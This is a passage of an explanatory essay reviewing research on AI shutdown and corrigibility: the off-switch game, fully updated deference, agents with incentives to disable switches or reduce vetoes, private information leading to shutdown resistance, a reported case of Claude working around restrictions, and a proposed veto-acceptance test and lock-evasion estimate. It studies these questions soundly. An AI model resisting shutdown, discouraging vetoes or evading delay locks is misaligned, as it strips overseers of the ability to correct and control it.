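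### What later work changed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that their robot makes one decision and that the off switch is its only way to learn what the human wants. If it could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather information and decide for itself.

Learning also weakens the agent's incentive to defer. Suppose the owner has approved hundreds of similar edits, and the agent's confidence in the next one has risen from 60% to 99%. The rate of owner mistakes it can tolerate then drops from 43% to 2%. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it can from people has no reason to keep deferring to them, even if what it learned is wrong.

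Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made a serious error in specifying the agent's initial beliefs and goals. People need the button most when the design has gone wrong. Carey proposed combining a small, verified module that can override the agent with an agent that has no incentive to remove or ignore it. A timelock outside the agent's control could serve as the module, but it doesn't ensure that the agent lacks that incentive.

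The human in the original game also knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) lets each side see things that the other can't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the result: private information can lead even an agent that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. For instance, the email agent may have confirmed a supplier's new address in a way the owner hasn't seen. The owner would reasonably suspect fraud and veto the edit, and the agent could foresee this. Including the agent's evidence in the announcement would reduce such mistakes, provided the owner can check it independently.

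Other researchers have asked whether the agent has to be uncertain at all. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates what a human wants from the human's messages. Unless the human is fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about that estimate. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) avoids this requirement by giving the agent separate goals in a strict order of priority. The agent compares its options on safety first and considers the task only to break a tie. In the worked example, no gain from a change could then outweigh the loss of the veto, however confident the agent was. The proof assumes that the agent really has this order of priorities, which training may not produce.

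*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an agent should also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Such an agent might have no preference between a future in which its owner vetoes a change and one in which the owner doesn't. Many researchers have noted that it is difficult to keep such an agent useful.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled. A human veto is a permanent risk to that goal, so anything that makes a veto less likely has some value to the agent. Giving the agent a goal that includes human welfare doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent could make people less likely to use their veto while hurting no one. But Clark's definition of "settled" also requires the agent to expect no useful correction of its own mistakes. An email agent that knows exactly what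 its owner wants can still misread an invoice. If it takes that possibility into account, it has a reason to welcome review even if it has no doubts about its goal.

### Idealized agents and current models

All these results concern idealized agents. Everitt and colleagues assumed a perfectly rational agent that knows what each change to itself would do. A current language model has no written utility function and doesn't necessarily calculate the value of waiting before it acts. It may respect a veto because its training rewarded following instructions, or ignore one because its training rewarded finishing the task. Clark treats it as an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

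Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has worked around restrictions in tests and internal use, and that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

A developer can study how a model responds to vetoes by letting it propose harmless improvements to its own instructions in a test environment, vetoing half of them at random and recording how often the model accepts the vetoes. The developer could then vary the delay, the model's confidence and the apparent quality of the vetoes to see whether the model becomes less cooperative where the theory predicts. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual, so cooperation would be weaker evidence than resistance.

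A model's cooperation makes a lock more dependable, even if the model doesn't always cooperate. If a model tried to get around a delay in 5% of cases and the lock failed against 1% of those attempts, about one change in 2,000 would escape the delay. This assumes the lock's chance of failing doesn't depend on which changes the model tries to rush. If the model helped write the lock, the same training fault could affect both the model's behavior and the lock, and the true rate could be much closer to one in 20.
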